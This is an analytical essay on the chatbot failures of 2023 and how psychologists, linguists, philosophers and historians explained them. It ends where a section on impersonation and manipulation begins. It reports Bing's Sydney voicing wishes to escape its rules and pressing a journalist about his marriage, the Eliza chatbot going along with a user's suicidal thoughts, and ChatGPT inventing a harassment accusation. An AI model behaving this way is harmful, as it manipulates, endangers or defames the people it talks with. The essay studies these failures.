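# How scholars from outside AI explained the chatbot failures of 2023, and what policy took from them

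## The chatbot failures of 2023 and the scholars from other fields who explained them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary prose. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and by February 2023 Microsoft and Google had announced their own. Several of these programs then failed in public. They produced invented facts and newspaper articles, one produced declarations of love to a journalist, and a Belgian widow blamed another for her husband's death.

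Engineers usually gave short explanations. Psychologists, linguists, philosophers and historians did much of the explaining, in essays, interviews and, in a few cases, testimony to legislators. They disagreed about the main danger. Some thought it was false statements, while others pointed to machines that pass for human and manipulate people's feelings, or to AI systems that nobody could direct or stop. Governments were drafting rules for AI at the same time, so it matters which of these accounts officials heard and whether those accounts affected the rules.

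### How a language model produces text

Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a mathematical function that engineers fit to a huge collection of text. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to every word (or fragment of a word) that could come next. The chatbot picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Before release, engineers refine the model in a second stage, called post-training, using human ratings and test questions. Some chatbots, including Bing's, also give the model search results, but the basic process has no step that checks the finished sentence against the facts.

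It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think that is a mistake, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time. Their explanation is statistical. Imagine a program that has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

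error rate in generated text ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact inequality subtracts two corrections, one for the ratio of valid to invalid statements and one for how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both are small in the cases of interest.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells. But no pattern links a person to one of 365 possible birthdays, so the model has little to go on if the training text mentions the date once or never. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then by this calculation the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Grammar and tone also follow patterns that the model learns in training, so its false sentences are as polished as its true ones.

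Post-training reduces the problem but does not remove it, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of the standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

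### Four failures

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*. The company's promotional material showed someone asking Bard which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer credited the telescope with the first pictures ever taken of a planet outside the solar system. As Bove (2023) explained in *A robot's $100 billion error*, the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before Webb's launch. NASA (2022) had announced Webb's first direct picture of such a planet in September 2022, and Payload, a space-industry newsletter, attributed Bard's error to phrasing that turned Webb's first picture into the first taken by any telescope.

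Astrophysicists caught the mistake. Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reproduces a correction that one of them posted on Twitter on 7 February. The next day shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 8%. The headline figure of a $100 billion loss is high, since Bove's two valuations, $1.35 trillion the week before and $1.27 trillion that Wednesday, differ by about $80 billion.

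Microsoft's trouble began a week later, on the evening of 14 February, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours with the new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how he introduced the psychoanalyst Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and encouraged the chatbot to answer in that spirit. The replies included wishes to escape its rules and to be alive. Later the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and produced a declaration of love. For much of the next hour it kept repeating that Roose did not love his wife. Roose admitted that he had pushed the program well beyond normal use. He also wrote that he no longer considered factual error the biggest problem with such systems, and now worried that they would learn to influence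 people, and perhaps one day carry out dangerous acts themselves.

That week, Fortune (2023) reported, Bing also gave other testers the year as 2022 and told those who corrected it to "change their attitude". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) described an earlier complaint, which a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, quoting insults from a chatbot named Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020.

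On 15 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had expressed love and dark wishes.

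On 28 March the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot named Eliza. An American start-up had built it on GPT-J, a freely available language model. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, which summarised the report, the man had become increasingly anxious about the climate and came to depend on the conversations. *La Libre* read them and found that the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning and did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicidal thoughts. His widow believed that he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agreed. Their judgement deserves weight, but his widow had worried about his state of mind before the intense conversations began, and extracts from a chat log cannot show what would have happened without the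 chatbot. The start-up's founder said that it now directs people who express suicidal thoughts to prevention services.

The fourth case concerned a falsehood about a living person. Eugene Volokh, a law professor in Los Angeles who was studying liability for chatbot output, asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools, with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT gave five, and Volokh told The Washington Post that three appeared to be false (*ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts*, 5 April 2023). One of those three was a claim that Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska. It cited a *Washington Post* article from March 2018. There had been no trip and no accusation, and the newspaper could not find the article. When its reporters put Volokh's question to Bing, Bing repeated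 the claim and cited, among other sources, a column in which Turley had just complained about it.

It was unclear who was liable for a chatbot's false statements, and the *Post*'s legal sources could not predict how a court would treat a false statement that no person had written. In early June a radio host in Georgia sued over ChatGPT output that accused him of embezzlement. The host of the National Constitution Center's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and New Speech Frontiers* (2023) introduced the case as the first defamation suit of its kind.

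### The debate in 2023

By the time of that lawsuit the argument had moved well past individual products.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–8 February | Google announces Bard; astrophysicists correct its demonstration |
| 14–17 February | Roose talks with Sydney and publishes his account; Microsoft shortens Bing's conversations |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
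| 28 March | *La Libre* reports the Belgian death |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 5 April | *The Washington Post* reports the false accusation against Turley |
| 28 April | The historian Yuval Noah Harari publishes an essay on AI and language in *The Economist* |
| 16 May | The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testifies to a US Senate subcommittee; the philosopher Daniel Dennett publishes an essay on "counterfeit people" in *The Atlantic* |
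| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| Early June | A Georgia radio host sues OpenAI for defamation |
| 1–2 November | The British government hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The events happened close together, which makes influence hard to trace. A senator who worried about chatbots in mid-May could have been reacting to Sydney, the pause letter, the Belgian death or a scholar's essay about any of them.

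### Who counts as a non-specialist expert

A non-specialist expert is a scholar with standing in another field (psychology, linguistics, philosophy, history) who speaks publicly about AI but does not build or study AI systems as a main occupation. The term does not imply that these scholars are right or wrong, or that they are pretending to be AI specialists. *Pseudoexpertise*, a conceptual analysis of false experts, distinguishes people who pose as authorities in a field from scholars who merely comment on it, such as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson when he talks about philosophy.

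Harari clearly counts as a scholar from outside AI. He trained as a historian of medieval warfare, became famous for popular histories of humankind, and has never made a living from research on AI systems. Dennett, who died in 2024, is a slightly less obvious case because he had written about machine intelligence for decades and helped run an early public contest for chatbots. He also counts, because his occupation was the philosophy of mind.

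Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. She is an AI specialist if the field includes studying how AI systems affect people and their habits. She counts as an outsider under a narrower definition, which covers only how the systems work. The narrower definition is more useful here because the usual complaint against outsiders concerns their technical claims.

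Emily Bender, a critic of chatbots, works in a field closely related to AI, although the press often introduces her simply as a linguist. She is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who specialises in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language, and she trains people who go on to build language technology.

Marcus is the hardest to classify. He taught psychology at New York University and studied how children acquire language, but he also founded a machine-learning company, which Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded a robotics company. Mollman's article in *Fortune* calls him "an A.I. expert" without mentioning psychology. He is best treated as a borderline case. If politicians listened to him, it may have been as much for his experience as a founder as for his work in cognitive science, so his example alone cannot show that scholars from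 outside AI influenced anyone.

The line between AI experts and outside scholars was never firm. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey of expert opinion that asked respondents for their discipline. Of the 170 answers listed, 107 were computer science, 20 were philosophy and 14 were psychology or cognitive science. The last two groups, a fifth of the total, came from disciplines that the newspapers of 2023 would have presented as outside AI.

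### Whether to listen to them

Microsoft's remark about long sessions addresses what happened in the machine, but a chatbot failure is also an event in somebody's life. Psychologists are the people to ask why Roose, who understood roughly how language models work, could hardly sleep afterwards, or how an anxious man came to need a chatbot morning and night. Lawyers know how much harm a false accusation does and how hard it is to undo, and historians know something about what happens to institutions when people stop trusting what they read. On this argument, the scholars were speaking about their own subjects, and the engineers strayed outside theirs when they pronounced on social harm. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes the same point about the pandemic, arguing that someone who can judge claims about the evolution of viruses will typically be unable to judge whether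 lockdowns do more good than harm.

Knowing a harm intimately does not reveal its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) suggested that algorithms may be as biased and flawed as the people who program them, and he called "garbage in, garbage out" the most obvious explanation for what had happened. He conceded that his own case might not reflect bias. Still, his explanation suggests that the remedy is cleaner training text and less partisan programmers. If Kalai and colleagues are right, that would not be enough, because a model can produce falsehoods even after training on flawless text, and the scoring of tests needs to change as well. Turley's phrase better fits Bing's later repetition of the story, where the input seems to have been a column about the falsehood.

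Philosophers call the general problem epistemic trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines trespassers as people who have the competence to judge well in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack it. Its leading example is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A historian who declares what a language model can or cannot understand may well lack both the evidence and the skill.

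Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and he thinks that each of them seldom works:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add. An outsider is rarely in a position to know this.
- The outsider's own evidence already settles the matter. If it did, one would have to explain why informed people were still arguing.
- Skills carry over from one field to the other. Sometimes they do. In an experiment from 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when they had to shoot at a submerged target at a new depth. But people who fail to carry a skill over often believe that they have succeeded, and skill does not supply missing evidence. A philosopher may analyse the concept of lying superbly and still not know what post-training rewards.

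The objection is serious, but it applies to engineers as well as to philosophers and historians. Ballantyne himself stresses that many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining why the conversations with Eliza went as they did takes both engineering and psychiatry, so anyone who knows only one of them is trespassing. On some points there was also little specialist knowledge for an outsider to ignore. Scott could not explain Sydney's outbursts, and the analysis by Kalai and colleagues appeared two and a half years later.

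Ballantyne also allows that scholars can legitimately comment on another field if they learn it, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or if they make conditional claims. For example, a scholar could argue that if engineers show that training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true, then a certain moral or conceptual conclusion follows. Such claims stay within the scholar's own competence. They are also less quotable, which may be why newspaper essays contain so few of them.

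In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more generous to trespassers than Ballantyne in one respect: they think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised. They are stricter in thinking that outsiders almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and when to be cautious in dissent, which comes only from long experience in a field. Outsiders had many chances to make that kind of error in the early chatbot debate, because they had to guess which of the quarrelling AI researchers represented a settled view and which represented a faction.

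In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion responded to Ballantyne's argument by asking who draws the boundaries of expertise. The question matters for chatbots because if only people who build the systems count as experts on them, most of the experts will work for the companies under criticism. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert", raises a different concern, that people with formal credentials crowd out people with direct knowledge. Gupta described Sydney's behaviour in November 2022, on Microsoft's own website, and the public took no notice until a columnist had the same experience.

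It makes more sense to judge a scholar's claims one by one than to accept or dismiss them all. Dennett and Harari can draw on evidence from their own fields when they write about how deception affects trust, but when they predict what a model will be able to do next, they are repeating what others have told them, and the prediction is as reliable as its source.

### Framing and the policy agenda

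Framing means presenting a problem so that one cause, one judgement and one remedy stand out, and it need not involve any falsehood. The same facts about Roose's evening with Sydney can support three framings. In the truth framing, the fault is that the chatbot's statements about his marriage were unfounded, like its error about the year, and developers should make chatbots more accurate. In the manipulation framing, the fault is that a machine presented itself as a lover and pressed a man to leave his wife, whether or not its statements were accurate, and the law should restrict machines that pose as persons. In the loss-of-control framing, the fault is that Microsoft released a system whose behaviour its own chief technology officer could not explain, which leads to demands for testing before release, or for a halt. Microsoft instead treated the episode as a product fault and shortened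 the conversations.

The policy agenda is the set of problems and remedies that officials are seriously considering at a given time. It leaves out news stories that run for weeks without any official taking them up, and it includes many proposals that never become law. The Belgian death received at least some official consideration. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family, called the case "a grave precedent" and announced that he intended to act against the misuse of AI. He also insisted that "content publishers" could not avoid their responsibilities, a framing that treats a conversation with a machine as a publication and the company behind the machine as its publisher.

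## Falsehood, confabulation and indifference to truth

People who saw false statements as the main danger of chatbots disagreed about what kind of falsehood these were, and the choice of word affects the remedy. Someone who sees the statements as mistakes will want to measure and reduce them, while someone who thinks a chatbot has no relation to the truth at all will want to keep it out of courts and hospitals, even if it scores well on tests of accuracy.

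### Error, lie, confabulation and bullshit

An error is a statement that does not match the facts, however it arose. On the traditional philosophical account, a lie requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and wants the hearer to think it is true.

In medicine, confabulation means that a patient produces false memories without trying to deceive anyone, as *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) explains. In a chatbot, it means a fluent, confident statement with no basis in fact, which engineers usually call hallucination. According to *Confabulation* (2024), some writers prefer the medical term because it does not suggest that a program has senses or consciousness, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and does not hint at malice.

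The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" in his essay *On Bullshit* as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike bullshitters, liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A typical bullshitter is a student who writes a confident essay without having done the reading, and some of the student's sentences may well be true. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshitters need not deceive anyone about the facts, but they do misrepresent what they are up to, which he calls their "enterprise".

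### The invented newspaper article

The accusation against Jonathan Turley shows how the four notions differ in practice. According to The Washington Post, ChatGPT's answer placed Turley at the wrong law school (Georgetown), quoted a complaint about "sexually suggestive comments" and dated the supposed *Post* article 21 March 2018. The *Post* found one article from that month that mentioned him, published on 25 March, in which he talked about a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti.

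The answer was wrong about the employer, the trip, the complaint and the article. The remedy for error is accuracy testing, in which developers ask a chatbot many questions with known answers and count the failures. Testing shows how often a chatbot goes wrong on average, but it would probably not have caught this accusation, because few test-writers would think to ask about Turley.

"Lie" does not fit, since there is no sign that ChatGPT had a belief about Turley and contradicted it. The word is attractive because it implies that somebody is to blame and should be held liable. But the case for liability does not depend on calling the output a lie, because courts can hold a company responsible for carelessness without finding that anybody lied.

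"Confabulation" describes the result best. The answer attached an invented story to a real professor and a real newspaper, and presented it as a press citation. Labelling is the natural remedy, and companies adopted it early. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, collected the notices that accompanied popular chatbots, including a warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Such notices are weak because they apply equally to every answer, so Eugene Volokh still had to check all five accusations to learn which appeared to be false.

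Frankfurt's notion explains that mixture. The same process produced the apparently genuine cases and the invented ones, and nothing in the output distinguished them. If chatbots work this way, it makes sense to keep them out of some uses altogether, such as answering questions about the misconduct of named people. OpenAI's product later did something a little like this with Turley. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that ChatGPT broke off when users asked about him. Such a block protects one person but also withholds everything true that ChatGPT could have told people about him.

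Confabulation and bullshit are compatible diagnoses, because the first describes what the chatbots produced and the second describes how they produced it. The dispute that matters is whether such programs are inherently indifferent to truth or were indifferent because of how companies trained them in 2023.

### Chiang's photocopier

On 9 February 2023, the day after Google's shares fell, *The New Yorker* published an early explanation, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023). The essay compared language models to image files that save space by discarding detail. Ted Chiang writes science fiction and technical manuals, so he is not strictly a scholar from another field, but his essay, like the scholars' work, offered an explanation of chatbot failures.

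He began with a German construction company whose photocopier altered a floor plan in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save memory, the machine stored similar-looking patches of the page only once and reused them. It printed the wrong numbers sharply, so readers lacked the warning that a blur would have given them.

Chiang argued that ChatGPT fabricates because a language model is much smaller than its training text. It cannot store that text word for word, so it keeps statistical regularities instead. Any program that reconstructs text from those regularities must estimate what is missing. Because the model is good at grammar, its estimates read as clearly as the rest of its output. Chiang concluded that a program that has discarded 99% of the original should be expected to fabricate much of what it produces.

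Chiang then asked whether good compression might amount to understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out and store the rules of arithmetic. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had evidently not done so, because it was almost always right about two-digit numbers but only about 10% of the time with five digits. Its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the one. Chiang concluded that the model had a superficial approximation of arithmetic. It looked cleverer in prose because people take rewording as a sign of learning, as teachers do when a student puts the textbook into their own words.

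Chiang proposed a test of his own thesis, writing that the analogy would no longer apply if companies became willing to train new models on text that older models had written. The evidence so far is mixed. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators deteriorated when researchers trained them repeatedly on a mixture of real data and their own output. However, developers now commonly train language models partly on text from other models, after selecting and checking it. The checking adds information that the raw output lacked, so Chiang's comparison holds up better for unfiltered text than for the text that companies use.

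### The linguists' argument about explanation

A month later Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, made a more ambitious claim in *The New York Times*. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists. Jeffrey Watumull directed AI work at a technology company, so only two of the three were outsiders. They argued that falsehood was a symptom of something that programs like ChatGPT could not do at all:

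1. Children learn a grammar quickly from very little data, because an inborn universal grammar limits the languages that humans can acquire.
2. ChatGPT and similar programs have no such limits. They learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round.
3. Intelligence consists in explanation, which covers what could not be the case as well as what is. "The apple falls" is a description. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity.
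4. Machine learning only describes and predicts, so its predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".
5. Moral thought likewise needs principles that limit what one may do. A program without them will either endorse anything or, once its programmers have restrained it, refuse to commit itself.

To support the point about morality, they printed an exchange in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable. The program summarised both sides and said it had no perspective of its own, which reminded them of "the banality of evil". But they also wrote that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions. If so, the exchange is better evidence of OpenAI's choices than of the limits of machine learning.

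The inference from learning to judgement is also weak, because people can learn the flat-earth theory too, and have to if they want to refute it. The three also reported no test of their main linguistic example, the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". They thought such programs "may well" misread it as meaning that John will not talk to anyone.

The claim that these programs cannot explain or reason is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), relayed the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported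 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent outgrows every polynomial. The proofs therefore establish by argument that something could not be the case, and both came with versions that a computer can check line by line.

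These successes were part of a wider wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics over six months of that wave. Chiang's evidence from arithmetic is also out of date. Chomsky and colleagues had argued that machine learning programs "cannot" reach such understanding. A defender of the linguists could reply that the systems of 2026 had much more training than the ChatGPT of 2023, especially in solving problems with checkable answers, but those systems are still machine learning programs.

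Their account of how children learn language still stands, since proving theorems does not show that a program learns from as little data as a child does. The proofs also do not show that confabulation has gone away. Reasoning can produce a proof but not a stranger's birthday, so a program may be excellent at proofs and still invent birthdays. For the same reason, it was a mistake to treat invented facts as evidence that a program could not reason.

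### Marcus and the cost of propaganda

Gary Marcus shared many of these doubts about understanding, but his essays that winter focused more on how people would use the programs. *AI's Jurassic Park Moment* (December 2022) argued that language models are unreliable, that anyone can use them to automate misinformation on an enormous scale, and that they are so cheap to run that the price of disinformation would fall towards zero. He repeated the warning to the US Senate in May 2023.

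This argument combines two problems that differ in intent. Nobody intends the falsehoods in confabulation, but in propaganda the user is lying, with the chatbot as a tool. Accuracy testing does nothing about propaganda. A more capable and reliable model could make it worse, since propagandists also benefit from correct names and dates. Remedies for propaganda would have to restrict users or trace where the text came from.

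### Whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea most thoroughly, in the 2024 article that Language Log discussed. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims.

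They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design indicates what they are, and engineers designed it to produce a likely continuation of a text, which makes it convincing rather than accurate. The three admit that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. They also accept that true sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT will say true things more often than chance, as a competent human bullshitter does.

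"ChatGPT is bullshit" was more tentative about hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a program can intend anything. The paper suggested that a case could be made, because ChatGPT's function is to seem like a normal conversation partner, which it is not.

This analysis explains why they rejected the rival terms. "Hallucination" suggests that the program has misperceived something and that better inputs would fix the problem, but they thought that using search engines and databases had largely failed to fix it. "Confabulation" suggests that something unusual happens when an answer is false, but in their view the program does exactly the same thing when the answer is true.

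Wachter and colleagues object that Frankfurt's bullshitter wants only to convince. That fairly describes a language model just after its first stage of training, but companies then refine the model, partly with ratings and examples that reward truthful answers. The company's aim of accuracy therefore constrains the output, alongside other aims such as helpfulness, and the result is not solely bullshit. But Wachter and colleagues also call language models "incidental truth tellers" and consider human feedback a poor guarantee of truth, because it tends to reward answers that sound right and questions that are easy to check.

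Kalai and colleagues, who explained confabulation statistically, cite further evidence against complete indifference: earlier studies in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate. If that information is present, further training can make the program use it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Philosophers may still refuse to call this concern for truth, but for a user, a program that declines to answer is quite different from a student who bluffs.

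The Glasgow philosophers use the unprepared student to illustrate what ChatGPT is, while Kalai and colleagues use students who bluff in written exams to illustrate how a marking scheme affects people who want a good grade. On their account, the indifference to truth comes largely from the exam, which can be changed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also suggest this. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a language model working with one cannot succeed just by sounding right, but biography and news have no comparable checker.

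### The word "hallucination"

Naomi Klein, an author and professor known for her books on capitalism and climate, objected to the companies' use of the word "hallucinate". In May 2023 she published an essay in *The Guardian* whose title said that AI's makers were hallucinating, not the machines. As ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023) summarises her argument, Klein believed that companies preferred this human and faintly mystical word to "errors" or "glitches" because it supports the myth that AI will be humanity's salvation. Romero (2023), in *AI's Greatest Lie*, admired how she turned the word against the executives who promote AI.

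Klein's claim about motive is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2020 classification of hallucinations in generated text, published two years before ChatGPT, so the companies adopted a term that researchers were already using. Her claim about effect is more plausible, and specialists have made similar ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people attribute human traits to language models, cites Mills and Angell, who call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer. It also cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who warn that describing a model's output as deliberate thought can give a "false sense of model capability".

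The alternatives to "hallucination" also invite comparison with a human mind, since patients confabulate and students and politicians bullshit. Only "error" avoids the comparison, but it leaves out the fluent, specific detail that made the accusation against Turley so persuasive. Kalai and colleagues keep "hallucination" and note that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perception. That note is probably enough for readers of technical papers, but it does not help people who see the word in a headline.

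### How often it happens

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The models OpenAI compared there had to answer without browsing the web. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues published results for two of the company's small models. The last column shows the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted.

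| Model | No specific answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one because it abstained more often. Its share of right answers was slightly lower, and when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. These figures apply to small models and one test, and are weak evidence about everyday use, where a chatbot can often look things up.

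Of two models with nearly the same share of right answers, one fabricated almost three times as often as the other. If fabrication followed simply from what a model had lost in compression, as in Chiang's analogy, the rates should have been similar. The difference is also hard to reconcile with the view that the design of language models makes them indifferent to truth, because both programs are language models and one was far more likely to withhold a guess.

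Kalai and colleagues give other examples that show how varied the failures are. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none gave the right title or year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. Failure to recall a fact cannot explain that mistake, because the word was in the question.

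For invented facts such as the dissertation title, they want the scoring of tests to stop rewarding guesses. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose guess has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from guessing. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is zero, as on most of the standard tests, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile only above a probability of one half, and a penalty of three points only above three quarters. Kalai and colleagues want such changes in the tests that developers already compete on. They expect little from adding a few specialised tests for hallucination, since the many other tests would go on rewarding guesses.

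One feature of their theory partly supports the Glasgow philosophers. The theory grew out of a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper, notes that this framework contains no "semantic" notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the kind of documents the training text comes from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, even a true statement is a hallucination if it is absent from Wikipedia, while a falsehood copied from Wikipedia is not. The 2025 analysis is more flexible because it lets researchers define errors as plausible falsehoods, but its central result assumes error-free training text. Real training text is full of errors, which a model can repeat without inventing anything.

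### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the fullest attempt to turn the truth framing into a rule. They named the harm "careless speech". By this they mean text that a model generates in response to a factual question, that the reader encounters as authoritative, and that has at least one of seven defects. Wachter and colleagues list them as:

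- false or invented statements
- reliance on a single viewpoint where several exist
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references to support factual claims
- references that do not come from the sources
- inaccurate summaries of sources

The researchers worry less about spectacular inventions than about slight inaccuracies that only an expert would notice. In their best example, which predates chatbots, an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people objected because few read the pages. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it produced English with an accent. They do not prove that the teenager's pages caused this, but the example shows how careless text could enter a model's training data and reach a much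 larger audience.

Wachter and colleagues class the accusation against Turley as harm to reputation, which defamation law already covers. They are more concerned with careless speech, which usually has no identifiable victim. Each instance misinforms one reader slightly, but over years careless speech makes public knowledge less accurate and less varied.

That is also why they found little European law that applied to it. Some professions and institutions have a duty to tell the truth, but private companies seldom do. The EU's Digital Services Act mainly regulates businesses that carry other people's content, and a chatbot company generates its own. The product liability rules under negotiation at the time covered death, injury, damaged property and lost data. In their reading, the AI Act's accuracy and transparency rules did not amount to a duty to tell the truth either.

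They found a more useful precedent in Germany. In 2011 the chairman of a food-supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. He lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice decided that the suggestions infringed his personality rights. The judges knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches rather than facts, but they concluded that users would expect a real connection and that Google was responsible because it prepared and ranked the suggestions itself. Google did not have to screen suggestions in advance, but once someone reported a false one, it had to act and prevent similar infringements.

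A similar ruling for chatbots would require a company to correct its model after a complaint. Turley could use such a right, but a speaker of Scots probably could not, because the German decision rested on damage to one man's reputation.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty based on the example of libraries, archives and scientific institutions. Providers would have to make their models more factually accurate, draw on a representative range of sources, report publicly on how they do so and involve the public in decisions about contested subjects. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the article, Wachter argued that current rules reward companies for limiting their liability and maximising profit "rather than making the technology more truthful".

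Some errors are mathematically unavoidable, but only for a model that always answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The duty is in any case to minimise careless speech, so unavoidable errors would not by themselves make compliance impossible.

The breadth of the definition is a more serious problem. A short answer that is entirely correct can be careless speech if it omits important context, and a regulator would have to decide which omissions count. The two halves of the duty can also conflict. A wider range of sources makes an answer more accurate when historians really dispute the question, but worse when one side is simply wrong, and someone has to judge which kind of question it is. Wachter and colleagues reply that their standard is procedural, in that it concerns how people investigate and justify claims and does not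 prescribe one body of doctrine. This reasonably answers the fear of an official truth, but the provider or the regulator must still decide whether a dispute is genuine.

Enforcement would be difficult too. When harm is slow and spread over the whole public, hardly anyone suffers enough to sue, so enforcing the duty would require an authority that inspects companies. It could start by requiring tests that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. This would address chatbots' failure to signal uncertainty and many of their invented claims. It would not address answers that are correct, confident and one-sided, because no factual test would mark them as wrong.

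## Impersonation and manipulation

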